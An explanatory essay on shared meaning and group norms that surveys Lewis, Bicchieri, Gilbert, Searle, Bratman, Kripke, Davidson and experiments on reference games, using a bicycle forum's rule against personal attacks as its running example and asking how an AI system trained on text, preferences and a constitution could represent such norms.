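# Shared meaning in groups, and how an AI system could represent group norms

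## What are shared meanings and group norms?

A shared meaning is an understanding of a word, category or practice that members of a group use with one another and expect one another to use. A group norm is a rule of conduct that depends on similar expectations. Philosophers and social scientists have long studied both, often using language, money, manners and traffic as examples. The subject now also matters in practice because companies build AI systems that answer questions, moderate discussions and draft text for groups whose rules those companies did not make.

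Suppose an online forum for people who repair old bicycles has a thousand members and a short list of rules, one of which is "No personal attacks". A member answers a question about brakes by saying that only someone who has never held a spanner could ask it. Another member reports the reply. Is the reply a personal attack?

Each member has her own opinion of the remark, and a poll would show the majority view. Suppose 600 of the thousand members find it harmless. Members also have expectations about what the others usually write and what the others think people ought to write. Most of those 600 would probably never post such a remark, because they believe the rest of the forum would take it badly. Finally, there is the written rule, which is three words long and contains nothing about spanners.

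Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A moderator could rewrite the rule without changing anyone's opinion. New members could shift the poll by 200 votes while everyone still expects the old line. After one heated week in which the moderators delete nothing, the expectations could collapse even though the rule and the private opinions haven't changed. So "what the forum thinks" is ambiguous, and people who argue about it are often talking about different things. In the sense of shared meaning given above, the expectations determine what "personal attack" means on the forum. It is the line members draw when they write to one another and count on others to draw too.

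### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential analysis of convention in 1969. People cannot have founded language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree in. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of speechless elders meeting to name the cow and the wolf. Lewis therefore wanted an account of convention that required no agreement, even a tacit one. He based it on coordination problems, situations in which people can fit their actions together for mutual benefit in several ways.

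The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates the idea with two people, A and B, who want to meet for dinner and do not care where. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is then *p* at Luigi's and 1 − *p* at Fabio's, so A should choose Luigi's whenever *p* is above one half, regardless of the quality of the food. If the two have met at Luigi's on the last ten Fridays, each expects the other to be there with probability close to 1. Neither gains by going elsewhere alone, so the arrangement is stable. It is also arbitrary, because the same reasoning would keep them at Fabio's if they had happened to meet there the first time. Game theorists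 call a combination of actions a Nash equilibrium if nobody gains by changing only their own action.

Lewis asks for more than that. His definition concerns a regularity in how members of a population behave when they meet the same kind of situation again and again. The regularity is a convention if the following conditions hold and the members have common knowledge (explained below) that they hold:

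1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. As long as all but one follow it, everyone wants the last person to follow it too.
5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want followed in the same way if all but one were following that instead.

Lewis later loosened this to allow exceptions. Roughly, a convention is a regularity people follow because they expect others to, when another would have worked as well. Nobody has to plan it. In a laboratory experiment called the naming game, pairs of players rewarded for matching can settle on a common name with no one in charge.

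Critics have challenged nearly every clause. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members know of no alternative, yet their way of speaking still looks conventional, so Burge argued that the arbitrariness comes from the situation and historical accident, not from what speakers believe. This seems true of the forum too, where a newcomer may think the local meaning of "personal attack" is the only one. The forum also fits the third condition imperfectly, because blunt members would like a narrow reading and thin-skinned members a wide one, though nearly all of them prefer some common line to none. The encyclopedia calls such cases impure coordination problems, and they are probably a better model than the dinner of how groups settle contested words.

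Margaret Gilbert's objection is more fundamental: Lewis's definition has no "ought" in it. A circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes that hardly anyone follows any more, and its members will still say that you *ought* to send one. Lewis had anticipated this kind of complaint in 1969, twenty years before Gilbert made hers. He argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks an established convention acts against her own preferences and everybody else's, and the others will reproach her. Gilbert answered that a tendency to become normative is not the same as being normative, and that rational people could in principle follow a Lewis convention without ever treating it as a standard.

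### Social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the "ought" its own concept, the social norm. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she reserves the term for situations where people's interests conflict but they could also gain together. Friends choosing a restaurant have no reason to cheat, but people arguing on a forum do, because an insult can win an argument even though a forum full of insults is worse for everyone.

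Her definition says when a rule is a social norm in a population. A large enough part of the population must know that the rule exists and applies to situations of the kind in question, and must have a conditional preference for following it. The preference depends on two beliefs:

- *Empirical expectations*: enough other people follow the rule.
- *Normative expectations*: enough other people expect me to follow it, and perhaps also prefer that I do and are ready to punish me if I don't.

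Empirical expectations are beliefs about behaviour. Normative expectations are second-order expectations, or beliefs about what other members believe or expect. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri uses this difference to distinguish social norms from conventions. Both need empirical expectations and a conditional preference, but a social norm also needs normative expectations.

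She also shows how a norm changes the incentives. The table below applies her version of the prisoner's dilemma to two forum members in an argument and ranks the outcomes for each, with "you" first.

| | Without a norm of civility | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay civil** | second, second | best, best |
| **You stay civil, the other insults** | worst, best | worst, third |
| **You insult, the other stays civil** | best, worst | third, worst |
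| **Both insult** | third, third | second, second |

Without the norm, insulting the other person is the better choice for you whatever she does. If she is civil, you get your best outcome instead of your second-best, and if she insults you, you get your third choice instead of your worst. She reasons the same way, so you both end up with your third choice. Once the norm exists and you hold the expectations that go with it, insulting a civil opponent drops to third, because you expect reproach or accept that others are entitled to expect better of you. You now do best by matching what the other person does, so the new game has two stable outcomes, mutual civility and mutual insult. Which one the forum reaches depends on what its members expect. A social norm is therefore a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that others follow it and think it should be followed.

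Each person has her own threshold for "enough", and what counts is whether she believes the group has reached it. A norm can also exist when nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night and hunted alone. They did this to avoid situations where their own rules of reciprocity would have obliged them to accept and repay help, or to share meat. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that they had no such rules.

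A habit can look just like a norm from outside, but it doesn't depend on what other people do. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and would continue even if their neighbours stopped. Bicchieri contrasts this with asking for a salary that matches one's education, which a person would be unlikely to do if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. A personal moral conviction doesn't depend on what others do either, though for a different reason. The fact that others did the same is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but not for murdering prisoners. On the forum, a member who stays polite only until others start fighting is following a norm, while one who would stay polite regardless is acting on a conviction or is just placid by temperament.

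The test in each case is whether the person would behave differently if she expected something different of others. In real cases, a practice within one group is often partly habit and partly norm. A review of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of handwashing, which some people do for their own health and others do partly because they expect it of one another.

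A norm also differs from personal approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief, what I think people should do, from a normative expectation, what I believe others think people should do, and reports that often only normative expectations affect behaviour. Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can therefore survive even if most members privately reject it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors disagree. In their account, which the encyclopedia also describes, a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know that such attitudes are this common. If every member of the bicycle forum secretly thought the ban on sarcasm silly, Bicchieri could still call it a norm, but Brennan and his co-authors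 could not. Her definition seems better for predicting what members will do, and theirs for predicting what members would defend if asked.

Social norms differ from written rules, which have an author, a date and often a stated penalty. Norms are informal, and people enforce them, if at all, by gossiping about, ridiculing or ignoring whoever breaks them. They also depend on context. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) point out in *Normativity* that hitting someone is fine in a boxing match but wrong in daily life. Similarly, the spanner remark might pass without comment in the forum's joke thread.

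### Common knowledge and common ground

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know. This can change what people do. Suppose that two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones wipe their faces. Both already knew that someone was messy, and neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other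 would have seen no messy face and wiped at once, so both wipe at the second ring. They could not have worked this out without the announcement. Similarly, a pinned post on a forum lets members know that the others can see it too, which identical private messages would not. It is doubtful that real people ever reach the endless series of levels, and some critics of Lewis reject his demand for it. Bicchieri does not assume that members have common knowledge of how many people follow a norm.

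Common ground is what the people in a conversation take each other to know and accept. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker did the most to develop the idea. Common ground is looser than common knowledge, because it can be false and because people can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it. Two longtime members of a bicycle forum may both understand "another spanner post" because each assumes the other remembers the quarrel it refers to, while a newcomer would be lost. Speakers add to the common ground as they talk, and they usually notice a gap in it only when a reply makes no sense.

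### Language models, preference training and constitutions

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Developers split a huge body of writing into short pieces, and the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, typically billions of them, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The finished model can write whole answers by repeating this prediction. Because it has to predict how people use words, it learns a lot about usage, including how people on forums use the phrase "personal attack".

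A model at this stage continues text, which is not yet the same as answering helpfully. Developers therefore usually add preference training, in which they adjust the model with people's choices between pairs of answers. The model produces two answers to one request, a person marks the better one, and the developers collect a great many such choices. Often they use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

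1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give one half. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.4, and if 95 choose A it is about 2.9. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

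A constitution for a model is a document that states, in ordinary language, the principles a developer wants the model's answers to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained models with such documents. In one procedure, the model drafts an answer, critiques the draft against one of the principles, and revises it. The developers then train the model on the revisions. They can also have a model choose which of two answers better follows the principles, and use those choices in place of some human ones. A constitution is rather like the forum's list of rules, in that people can read and amend it but somebody still has to decide what its words cover.

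### Two open questions

Philosophers disagree about whether a forum itself gives "personal attack" its meaning, or whether "the forum's meaning" is shorthand for what a thousand people believe about each other. Lewis and Bicchieri define conventions and norms entirely in terms of individuals' preferences and expectations. Gilbert thinks that group life rests on joint commitment, which people make together and no member can cancel alone. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless uses Bicchieri's theory as his example to argue that defining norms by individuals' attitudes is unsustainable.

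If Bicchieri is right, the forum's norm depends on what members believe the others do and what they believe the others think they should do. An AI system would then have to represent those beliefs to moderate the forum or speak for it. Its training text may include what members wrote, the preference data record which answers raters liked, and a constitution can hold the written rule, but it is not obvious that any of these sources contains the members' beliefs about each other.

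## Does a group's meaning go beyond what its members think?

The simplest answer is no. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that people who ascribe beliefs or attitudes to a group are speaking metaphorically about its members. When they say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. This is a summative account, which in its simple version says that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, reject the account but admit that it is likely to be anyone's first attempt to explain group belief, partly because it doesn't require a group mind.

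Much of this debate is about what groups believe and intend, and only indirectly about what their words mean. But a forum that counts the spanner remark as a personal attack has something very like a belief about it. Whatever makes that belief the forum's own should also help explain why the meaning is the forum's own.

### Adding up the members' beliefs

In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Margaret Gilbert argued that summative accounts don't fit what people ordinarily mean when they say a group believes something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates her point with a philosophy department. Every member believes that eating meat is immoral, but none of them says so, because each fears how colleagues and students would react. It would be odd to say the department believes eating meat is immoral. Nobody could announce it as the department's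 position, and each member may well think she is the only one who believes it.

An obvious fix is to say that a group believes something if most members believe it and this is common knowledge among them. This is the complex summative account. It deals with the silent department, but Gilbert has another kind of case. A company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess the new phone system, and both have the same members. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. The Dress Code Committee may well hold that spandex is unsuitable, while the Phone Committee has no view on it. The complex account can't explain this difference, because both committees have the same members, with the same beliefs and the same common knowledge.

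Summative accounts may also require too much. In Gilbert and Pilchman's example, Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and she agrees for the same reason. When Fred then grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her statement seems correct even if neither she nor Joe likes the weather. A summativist could fairly reply that Joe and Karen have told a polite fib together. Angelo Corlett has criticised examples like the two committees and defended the simple account, though most theorists side with Gilbert.

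In the bicycle forum example, the simple account implies that the forum considers the spanner remark harmless, because most members privately think so. The complex account implies that the forum has no view, because the members don't know that most of them think this. Both accounts leave out how members expect the others to take such a remark. Lewis and Bicchieri do better because they start from these expectations. Bicchieri's norms also apply to particular kinds of situation, so the same people can follow a norm in one committee but not in the other. An account can therefore be individualist without being summative, and Gilbert's examples don't refute individualism in general.

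Mohammad Shokri has proposed a similar account of belief. On his account, a group believes a proposition if and only if a sufficient majority of members believe it *given certain considerations that belong to the group*, and also believe that most of the others do. The Phone Committee presumably has no considerations of its own that bear on spandex, so the committee would have no belief about it.

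### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert's own account distinguishes joint commitments from personal ones. If Jake decides to go to the shop, he has committed himself to going, and he can cancel the commitment by changing his mind. Two or more people create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all. No one can cancel it without the others, unless they have some special understanding, and each owes it to the others to act accordingly. If two people are out walking together and one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to ask where she is going.

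On this account, a group believes something if and only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Roughly, they must speak and act, in the relevant settings, as if they were a single person who believes it. They needn't believe it themselves, and a dissenter can still say "Personally, I doubt it". Nobody in the silent department has expressed readiness for such a commitment, so the department has no belief about meat. People who serve on both committees can commit themselves as members of one and not as members of the other. Joe and Karen's exchange about the weather is enough to commit them both.

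Gilbert also treats social rules as joint commitments of a society. This supplies the "ought" that she found missing from Lewis. A member who reports the spanner remark thinks she has a right to complain about it, beyond disliking it or finding it unexpected. On Gilbert's account she does have that right, because the person who made the remark owed it to her and everyone else not to make it.

The obligations could also hold a group back. Gilbert suggested that scientists jointly committed to a belief are obligated not to question it, which would help explain why outsiders sometimes bring about scientific change. Andersen (2017) disputes that explanation, drawing on Donald MacKenzie's history of a famous mathematical proof.

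Philosophers have raised several other difficulties:

- **Circularity.** People form a joint commitment by communicating, and communicating already looks like something they do together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) suggests a way out, which is to allow more basic kinds of sharing that are not joint commitments. The price is that joint commitment no longer explains all of group life.
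- **Scale.** Raimo Tuomela doubts that every worker on an assembly line has expressed readiness to believe, with the rest of the company, that profits are down. Gilbert answers that members can jointly commit to accepting whatever a leader or board decides. On a forum, registering might count as such a commitment, though few newcomers would recognise it.
- **Belief or acceptance.** K. Brad Wray and others argue that a group can only *accept* a proposition, meaning that it adopts the proposition as a policy because it suits the group's goals. Belief is involuntary and aims at truth.

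Gilbert and Pilchman answer the last objection with an example of six strangers on a train. One says that it is too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. The six were not a group before that moment, so the group cannot have formed its belief at will, as acceptance would require. Gilbert and Pilchman also warn against assuming that group belief must have every feature of individual belief.

This doesn't fully answer a related objection from Jennifer Lackey. She imagines the directors of a tobacco company who all know that smoking is dangerous but agree on an official position that it isn't. If joint commitment is enough for group belief, the company seems to believe its official position, though it is plainly lying. This is a serious objection to a theory of belief but a much less serious one to a theory of norms. A forum's rule on personal attacks doesn't have to be true, and members who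 accept it without conviction can still follow it.

### Searle's we-intentions

John Searle holds that collective intentions exist in each person's mind. Suppose people are sitting on the grass when it begins to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. Each has the intention "I am running to the shelter". If they were actors making the same movements in a play, each would be doing her part in something that *we* are doing. For Searle, this we-intention is a basic kind of intention that can't be reduced to a set of I-intentions, even combined with beliefs about one another. Lepore (1998), in *Speech acts and intentionality*, gives the example of football players who each have an intention of the form "we intend to play football", which can't be reduced to a player's own intention to run twenty yards.

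Searle supported this with the example of business school graduates who have all learned that selfishness serves humanity best. Each pursues her own interests in order to help humanity and knows that the others are doing the same, but they are not acting together. They would be acting together if they had made a solemn pact on graduation day to help humanity by being selfish.

Searle places we-intentions in individual brains, so he allows that a person could have one while hallucinating all her partners. Many critics consider this fatal to his account, because if none of the actors in a play knew of the others' we-intentions, they would perform it together only by accident. Gilbert adds that a we-intention in one person's head can't put anybody else under an obligation. Searle regards the underlying capacity as biologically primitive and thinks other species share it. According to the Open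 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have claimed in many comparative studies that humans are the only primates with shared intentionality, while others report evidence of it in great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans.

Searle also uses collective acceptance to explain institutions. A five-dollar bill can buy lunch only because people collectively accept that such pieces of paper count as money. This acceptance gives a thing a function that its physical make-up doesn't provide, along with rights and duties. Similarly, a forum moderator has the right to delete posts because the members accept that she has it. In *Making the Social World* (2010), however, Searle conceded that collective acceptance need not involve cooperation. It can consist of each person's own recognition together with mutual knowledge that the others recognise the thing too, which is close to Lewis's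 view.

### Tuomela's we-mode

Tuomela distinguishes two ways of holding an attitude. People hold it in the I-mode when they hold it as private persons, even if it concerns the group. They hold it in the we-mode when they think and act as group members, bound by what the group has collectively accepted. A moderator who finds the spanner remark funny can delete it without hypocrisy, because she finds it funny in the I-mode and judges it in the we-mode.

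In his early work with Kaarlo Miller, Tuomela analysed a we-intention as an intention to do one's part in a joint action, together with beliefs that the others will do their parts and that everyone believes the action is possible. Searle offered his business-school example as a counterexample to this analysis. Tuomela replied that he had only meant to describe how the components of a we-intention work together, not to reduce we-intentions to I-intentions.

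For larger groups, Tuomela distinguishes the operative members, who have the authority to settle the group's view, from the rest. A group believes something when its operative members, acting in their positions, jointly accept it as the group's view and the others go along with it, or at least ought to. There must also be mutual belief about this at both levels. This describes companies well, and perhaps a moderated forum where three volunteers decide cases that most of the thousand members never hear about. Deborah Tollefsen objects that "the view of the group" means the same as the group's belief, which the definition was supposed to explain. Tuomela accepts that the account is circular but doesn't consider this a flaw, because he is stating when such claims are true, not breaking the concept into simpler ones.

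### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Michael Bratman tries to construct shared intention from ordinary individual intentions. He begins by explaining what adding them up leaves out. If you and I each intend to paint the same house, and we both know it, we might still paint it separately and take care to avoid each other. In his account, we intend to do something together, say paint the house, if and only if:

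1. I intend that we paint it, and you intend that we paint it.
2. Each of us intends that we do so in accordance with and because of both intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

Subplans mesh when we could carry them all out together. If we're painting something together, and I want to use a brush and you want to start at the top, our subplans mesh. If I insist on green all over and you insist on red, our subplans don't mesh, and we have no shared intention.

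J. David Velleman and others object that I can't intend that *we* paint the house, since it isn't up to me whether you do. Bratman answers that I can often predict that you will form the matching intention, and that each of us then partly settles whether we paint it. Others suspect that "we paint it" already contains the togetherness that the definition is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* suggests that this matters less if the aim is to say what shared intention consists of, because such a theory might tolerate a collective concept in what an individual intends. Bratman also denies that obligations are part of sharing an intention. People who act together usually acquire obligations, but in his view these come from separate moral principles, such as keeping faith with people who rely on you.

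The table below applies each account to Gilbert's cases. Searle and Bratman wrote mainly about intentions, so their rows treat holding a view as something people can intend to do together.

| Account | Does the silent department believe that eating meat is wrong? | Does the Phone Committee have a view on spandex? | Do Joe and Karen think it's a lovely day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | Yes | Yes | No |
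| Complex summative | No | Yes | No |
| Gilbert | No | No | Yes |
| Searle | No, nobody thinks of it as "our" view | No, unless members think of it as the committee's view | Yes, if each thinks of it as "our" view |
| Tuomela | No | No | Yes, acceptance is enough |
| Bratman | No | No, unless members intend to hold it as that committee | Yes, if each intends that they hold it and both know this |

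The last four rows largely agree, so the cases are evidence against adding up opinions but don't show which of the alternatives is right. To choose among them, we would need cases where the four disagree, such as when a member quietly stops taking part. Gilbert would say she has wronged the others, while Bratman would ask whether anyone was relying on her.

Perhaps no single theory fits every group, and each describes one way a group can come to have a view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that General Motors and the Federal Reserve might both believe that interest rates should be cut, but come to that belief through quite different arrangements among their members. Philip Pettit's argument starts from voting. Majorities on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent, so a group that wants coherent views may have to adopt one that most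 of its members reject.

### Does a speaker's meaning depend on the community?

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that other people affect even what a single speaker means. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought of each roughly as a large deciduous tree, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he relied on people in his community who could tell the trees apart. Similarly, many people who buy gold rings cannot test gold. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. The community as a whole knows how to determine what a word applies to, even though most speakers don't.

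Searle replied that anyone who knows that elms are not beeches already has two different concepts. Another possible reply is that the deference is in the speaker's head, as an intention to use "elm" for whatever the experts call elms. But what she refers to would still depend on the experts, so most of Putnam's point about reference still seems to hold. Putnam's argument is less helpful with words like "personal attack", because no one has expertise about insults comparable to a botanist's expertise about trees. A moderator's authority to rule on the word doesn't mean that she knows something about it that other members don't.

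Burge's example in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) doesn't require experts in Putnam's sense. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it is painful, and that it is less serious than cancer. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

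Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and inner experiences, in a community where doctors and other speakers also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, he could be right when he says he has arthritis in his thigh. His word has a different meaning, and according to Burge he also has different *thoughts*, because nobody in that community has our concept of arthritis. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference must come from how other people use the word.

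Critics say that the man has his own, broader concept, or that his false belief is about the English word "arthritis", not the disease. Burge replies that if the man had meant something else by the word, he could have told the doctor that he was right in his own sense. Instead, he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis. This is good evidence that he wants to use the word with its common meaning, though it is less clear that wanting to do so gives him the common concept. Brian Loar argued that the words we use to report the man's beliefs may follow public usage without capturing how he thinks, which is what we need to know to predict what he will do.

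### Kripke on following a rule

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke went further and asked whether one person considered alone could mean anything at all. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
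x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past answers fit both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should now say 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus.

You can't appeal to the instructions you gave yourself, because the same doubt applies to the words in them. Your disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle what you meant either, because your dispositions are finite and include your mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one still means addition, but gets it wrong. What she would say doesn't determine what she *ought* to say, as meaning is supposed to.

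Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the individual answers the sceptic. He holds instead that people are entitled to say someone means addition when her responses agree with theirs often enough. The community can then correct her, whereas for a person considered in isolation, whatever seems right to her would be right. Kripke avoids defining the correct sum as the one most people would give, since that definition would be a summative account of arithmetic.

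The forum has the same problem. Its past deletions fit many rules, some of which forbid remarks about tools and some of which don't. Neither those deletions nor the three-word rule determines what to do with the spanner remark. Members still tend to extend the rule in similar ways and correct those who don't. On Kripke's reading, they can speak of following the rule only because of this agreement.

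Simon Blackburn objected that a community faces the same problem as an individual, because its past answers are finite too and the sceptic can ask whether *all of us* meant quus. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker denied that Wittgenstein thought rules require a community. They read him as saying that a rule exists in a practice of applying it, and that a solitary person could have such a practice. Blackburn's objection seems right if the community is supposed to supply the fact that settles what a speaker means. It is less damaging if the community only supplies a way to distinguish what seems right to one speaker from what others will accept as right.

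### Davidson's two speakers

Donald Davidson thought that two people are enough for words to have meaning, and that they needn't use words in the same way. The title of his paper *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) comes from Sheridan's Mrs Malaprop, who says this when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her hearers understand her without having learned any convention that gives her words that meaning.

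Davidson explained this with two kinds of theory. A hearer's *prior theory* is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she talks. His *passing theory* is how he interprets her after adjusting for what she has just said. The speaker's passing theory is the one she intends him to use. They communicate if their passing theories match. The passing theory may fit only one conversation, so it isn't a language that a community could have taught them. Their prior theories may differ from each other and from everyone else's. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

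In *The Second Person* (1992), Donald Davidson argued that a person can't mean things alone. He thought a speaker needs someone else who reacts to the same objects and to her reactions, because otherwise nothing determines what she is talking about or when she is mistaken. He agreed with Kripke that thought is social but denied that it requires a whole community with a common way of speaking.

Michael Dummett replied that Davidson had the order backwards, because an individual's way of speaking is a partial and sometimes mistaken grasp of a common language, and speakers hold themselves responsible to that language. Mrs Malaprop would feel embarrassed rather than misunderstood if someone told her what "epitaph" means. Burge's patient behaves the same way. Davidson answered in *The Social Aspect of Language* (1994) that speakers have good practical reasons to talk like their neighbours, but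 that meaning something involves no obligation to do so.

Davidson seems right that people can understand each other without a shared convention, but his theory seems to have more trouble explaining understanding among strangers. Someone who pins "No personal attacks" to the top of a forum can't adjust to each of a thousand readers. She has to rely on the readers having similar prior theories, and on each reader relying on that similarity too, which is close to what Lewis meant by a convention. The two kinds of meaning may also be stages of one process, and psychologists have since modelled how understandings between pairs could grow into a community's conventions.

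### What is left to evidence

Gilbert's cases make it hard to maintain that a group's view is just what most of its members privately think. Putnam and Burge give good reasons to think that speakers often mean more by a word than they could explain. Neither conclusion requires a group mind, and a theory based on people's expectations of one another can accept both.

Several of the remaining disagreements depend on how people behave. If Gilbert is right, people should feel wronged when someone abandons a shared rule, even if they aren't harmed. Burge's argument relies on speakers accepting correction, and they might do so for "arthritis" but insist on their own sense of "personal attack". If Davidson is right, people should adapt to each other's odd usage within a conversation, and a common convention should be helpful but not necessary. The thought experiments don't show how similar people's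 interpretations are to begin with, or how those interpretations change when people talk.

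## How do people with different interpretations come to share one?

When two people talk about something that has no usual name, they often start with different ideas of what to call it and settle on one within minutes. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games. A speaker and a listener see the same set of odd figures, the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out, and the pair returns to the same figures repeatedly. The descriptions usually get shorter, as *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) explains. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". People who missed the early rounds often can't understand the short version.

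Speakers seem to shorten their descriptions of a figure only when they have evidence that the listener can do without the dropped words. Practice at describing the figures doesn't explain the shortening. When Hupet and Chantraine asked people to describe the same figures repeatedly for an imaginary partner who would see the descriptions later, the descriptions stayed as long as before or grew. In other experiments, speakers kept their descriptions long when they learned that the listener was choosing the wrong figures.

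Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, studied what happens when the listener changes. Each speaker told a partner how to arrange a set of unusual figures, and after six rounds repeated the task with a new partner. With a newcomer, speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. If the new partner had sat in on the first conversation as a silent participant, speakers kept the short names they had used there. Their descriptions were less efficient if he had not been a participant, even when he had heard the whole conversation and seen the figures.

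The overhearer knew the short names too, but knowing them wasn't enough. Speakers used them with people they could treat as having taken part in the conversation, and so as sharing common ground with them. Similarly, someone who has silently read a bicycle forum's whole archive may understand "another spanner post", but the members have no reason to assume that.

Once two people have settled on a name for something, they may keep using it even when a less specific one would do. In an experiment by Brennan and Clark, speakers called a shoe "the shoe" while it was the only one in view, and switched to "the pennyloafer" when other shoes appeared. When the other shoes disappeared, many went on saying "the pennyloafer".

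### From one partner to a community

A name that two people share isn't yet a convention of their community, and researchers had mostly modelled only one half of the process. In one kind of model, a speaker has a single set of word meanings for everybody and updates it after every conversation. She would then use the short name from her last conversation with a new partner, which real speakers don't do. In the other kind, she learns each partner's meanings separately, so she starts from nothing with every stranger and a common language never develops.

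Hawkins and colleagues combine the two in a hierarchical Bayesian model. It describes a speaker who has beliefs at two levels, about individual partners and about the community they come from, and who updates both by the rules of probability. It has three parts:

1. *Uncertainty about each partner.* The speaker isn't sure what a word means to the person in front of her. A doctor can assume that a new patient shares her meaning of "dog", but not of "sclerotic aorta". She gives a probability to each set of meanings that partner *k* might be using, written φ_k. Before they have talked, these probabilities come from her beliefs about the community, written Θ. Those beliefs cover what members generally mean by a word and how much they differ.
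2. *Learning from the partner.* She sees how the partner uses words and responds to them, which gives her data D_k. Sets of meanings that would have made this behaviour likely become more probable.
3. *Generalising to the community.* If several partners turn out to use a word in the same way, it becomes more likely that the community does, and she begins to expect it of strangers.

The central formula is Bayes's rule:

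P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

The left side is the joint probability, after a conversation, of a hypothesis about the partner's meanings and a hypothesis about the community's. It is proportional to (∝) the product of how well the partner's hypothesized meanings explain what the partner did, how common those meanings would be in such a community, and how plausible the hypothesis about the community was before the conversation. The speaker's resulting beliefs about φ_k are close to Davidson's passing theory.

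Learning about the community is slower than learning about individual partners. Suppose a speaker thinks that either 80% or 20% of a community would call a certain figure "the skater", and that the two possibilities are equally likely, so she gives a stranger a 50% chance of using the name. If her first partner uses it, the probability of the 80% hypothesis rises to 0.8, and the chance that the next partner will use the name is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After a second partner uses it, the chance is 76%, and after a third it is 79%. She can be almost certain that her past partners will use the name while still being unsure about new ones.

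The model also explains why descriptions start out long. The speaker weighs how well a description is likely to work against the effort of producing it. Suppose there are two figures, and she thinks each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the right one to her partner. Using one word has a 45% chance of misleading him, but if she uses both, the chance that both point to the wrong figure is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. If the two words conflict, he ignores them and is no worse off than before. The second word is therefore worth the effort at first. After a few successes she is confident of both words, so the second adds almost nothing and she drops it.

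The three models make different predictions about a speaker who meets one new partner after another:

| The speaker has | Is her description longer again for a new partner? | Does her first description get shorter from one partner to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| One set of meanings for everybody | No | Yes |
| Separate meanings for each partner | Yes | No |
| Beliefs at both levels | Yes | Yes |

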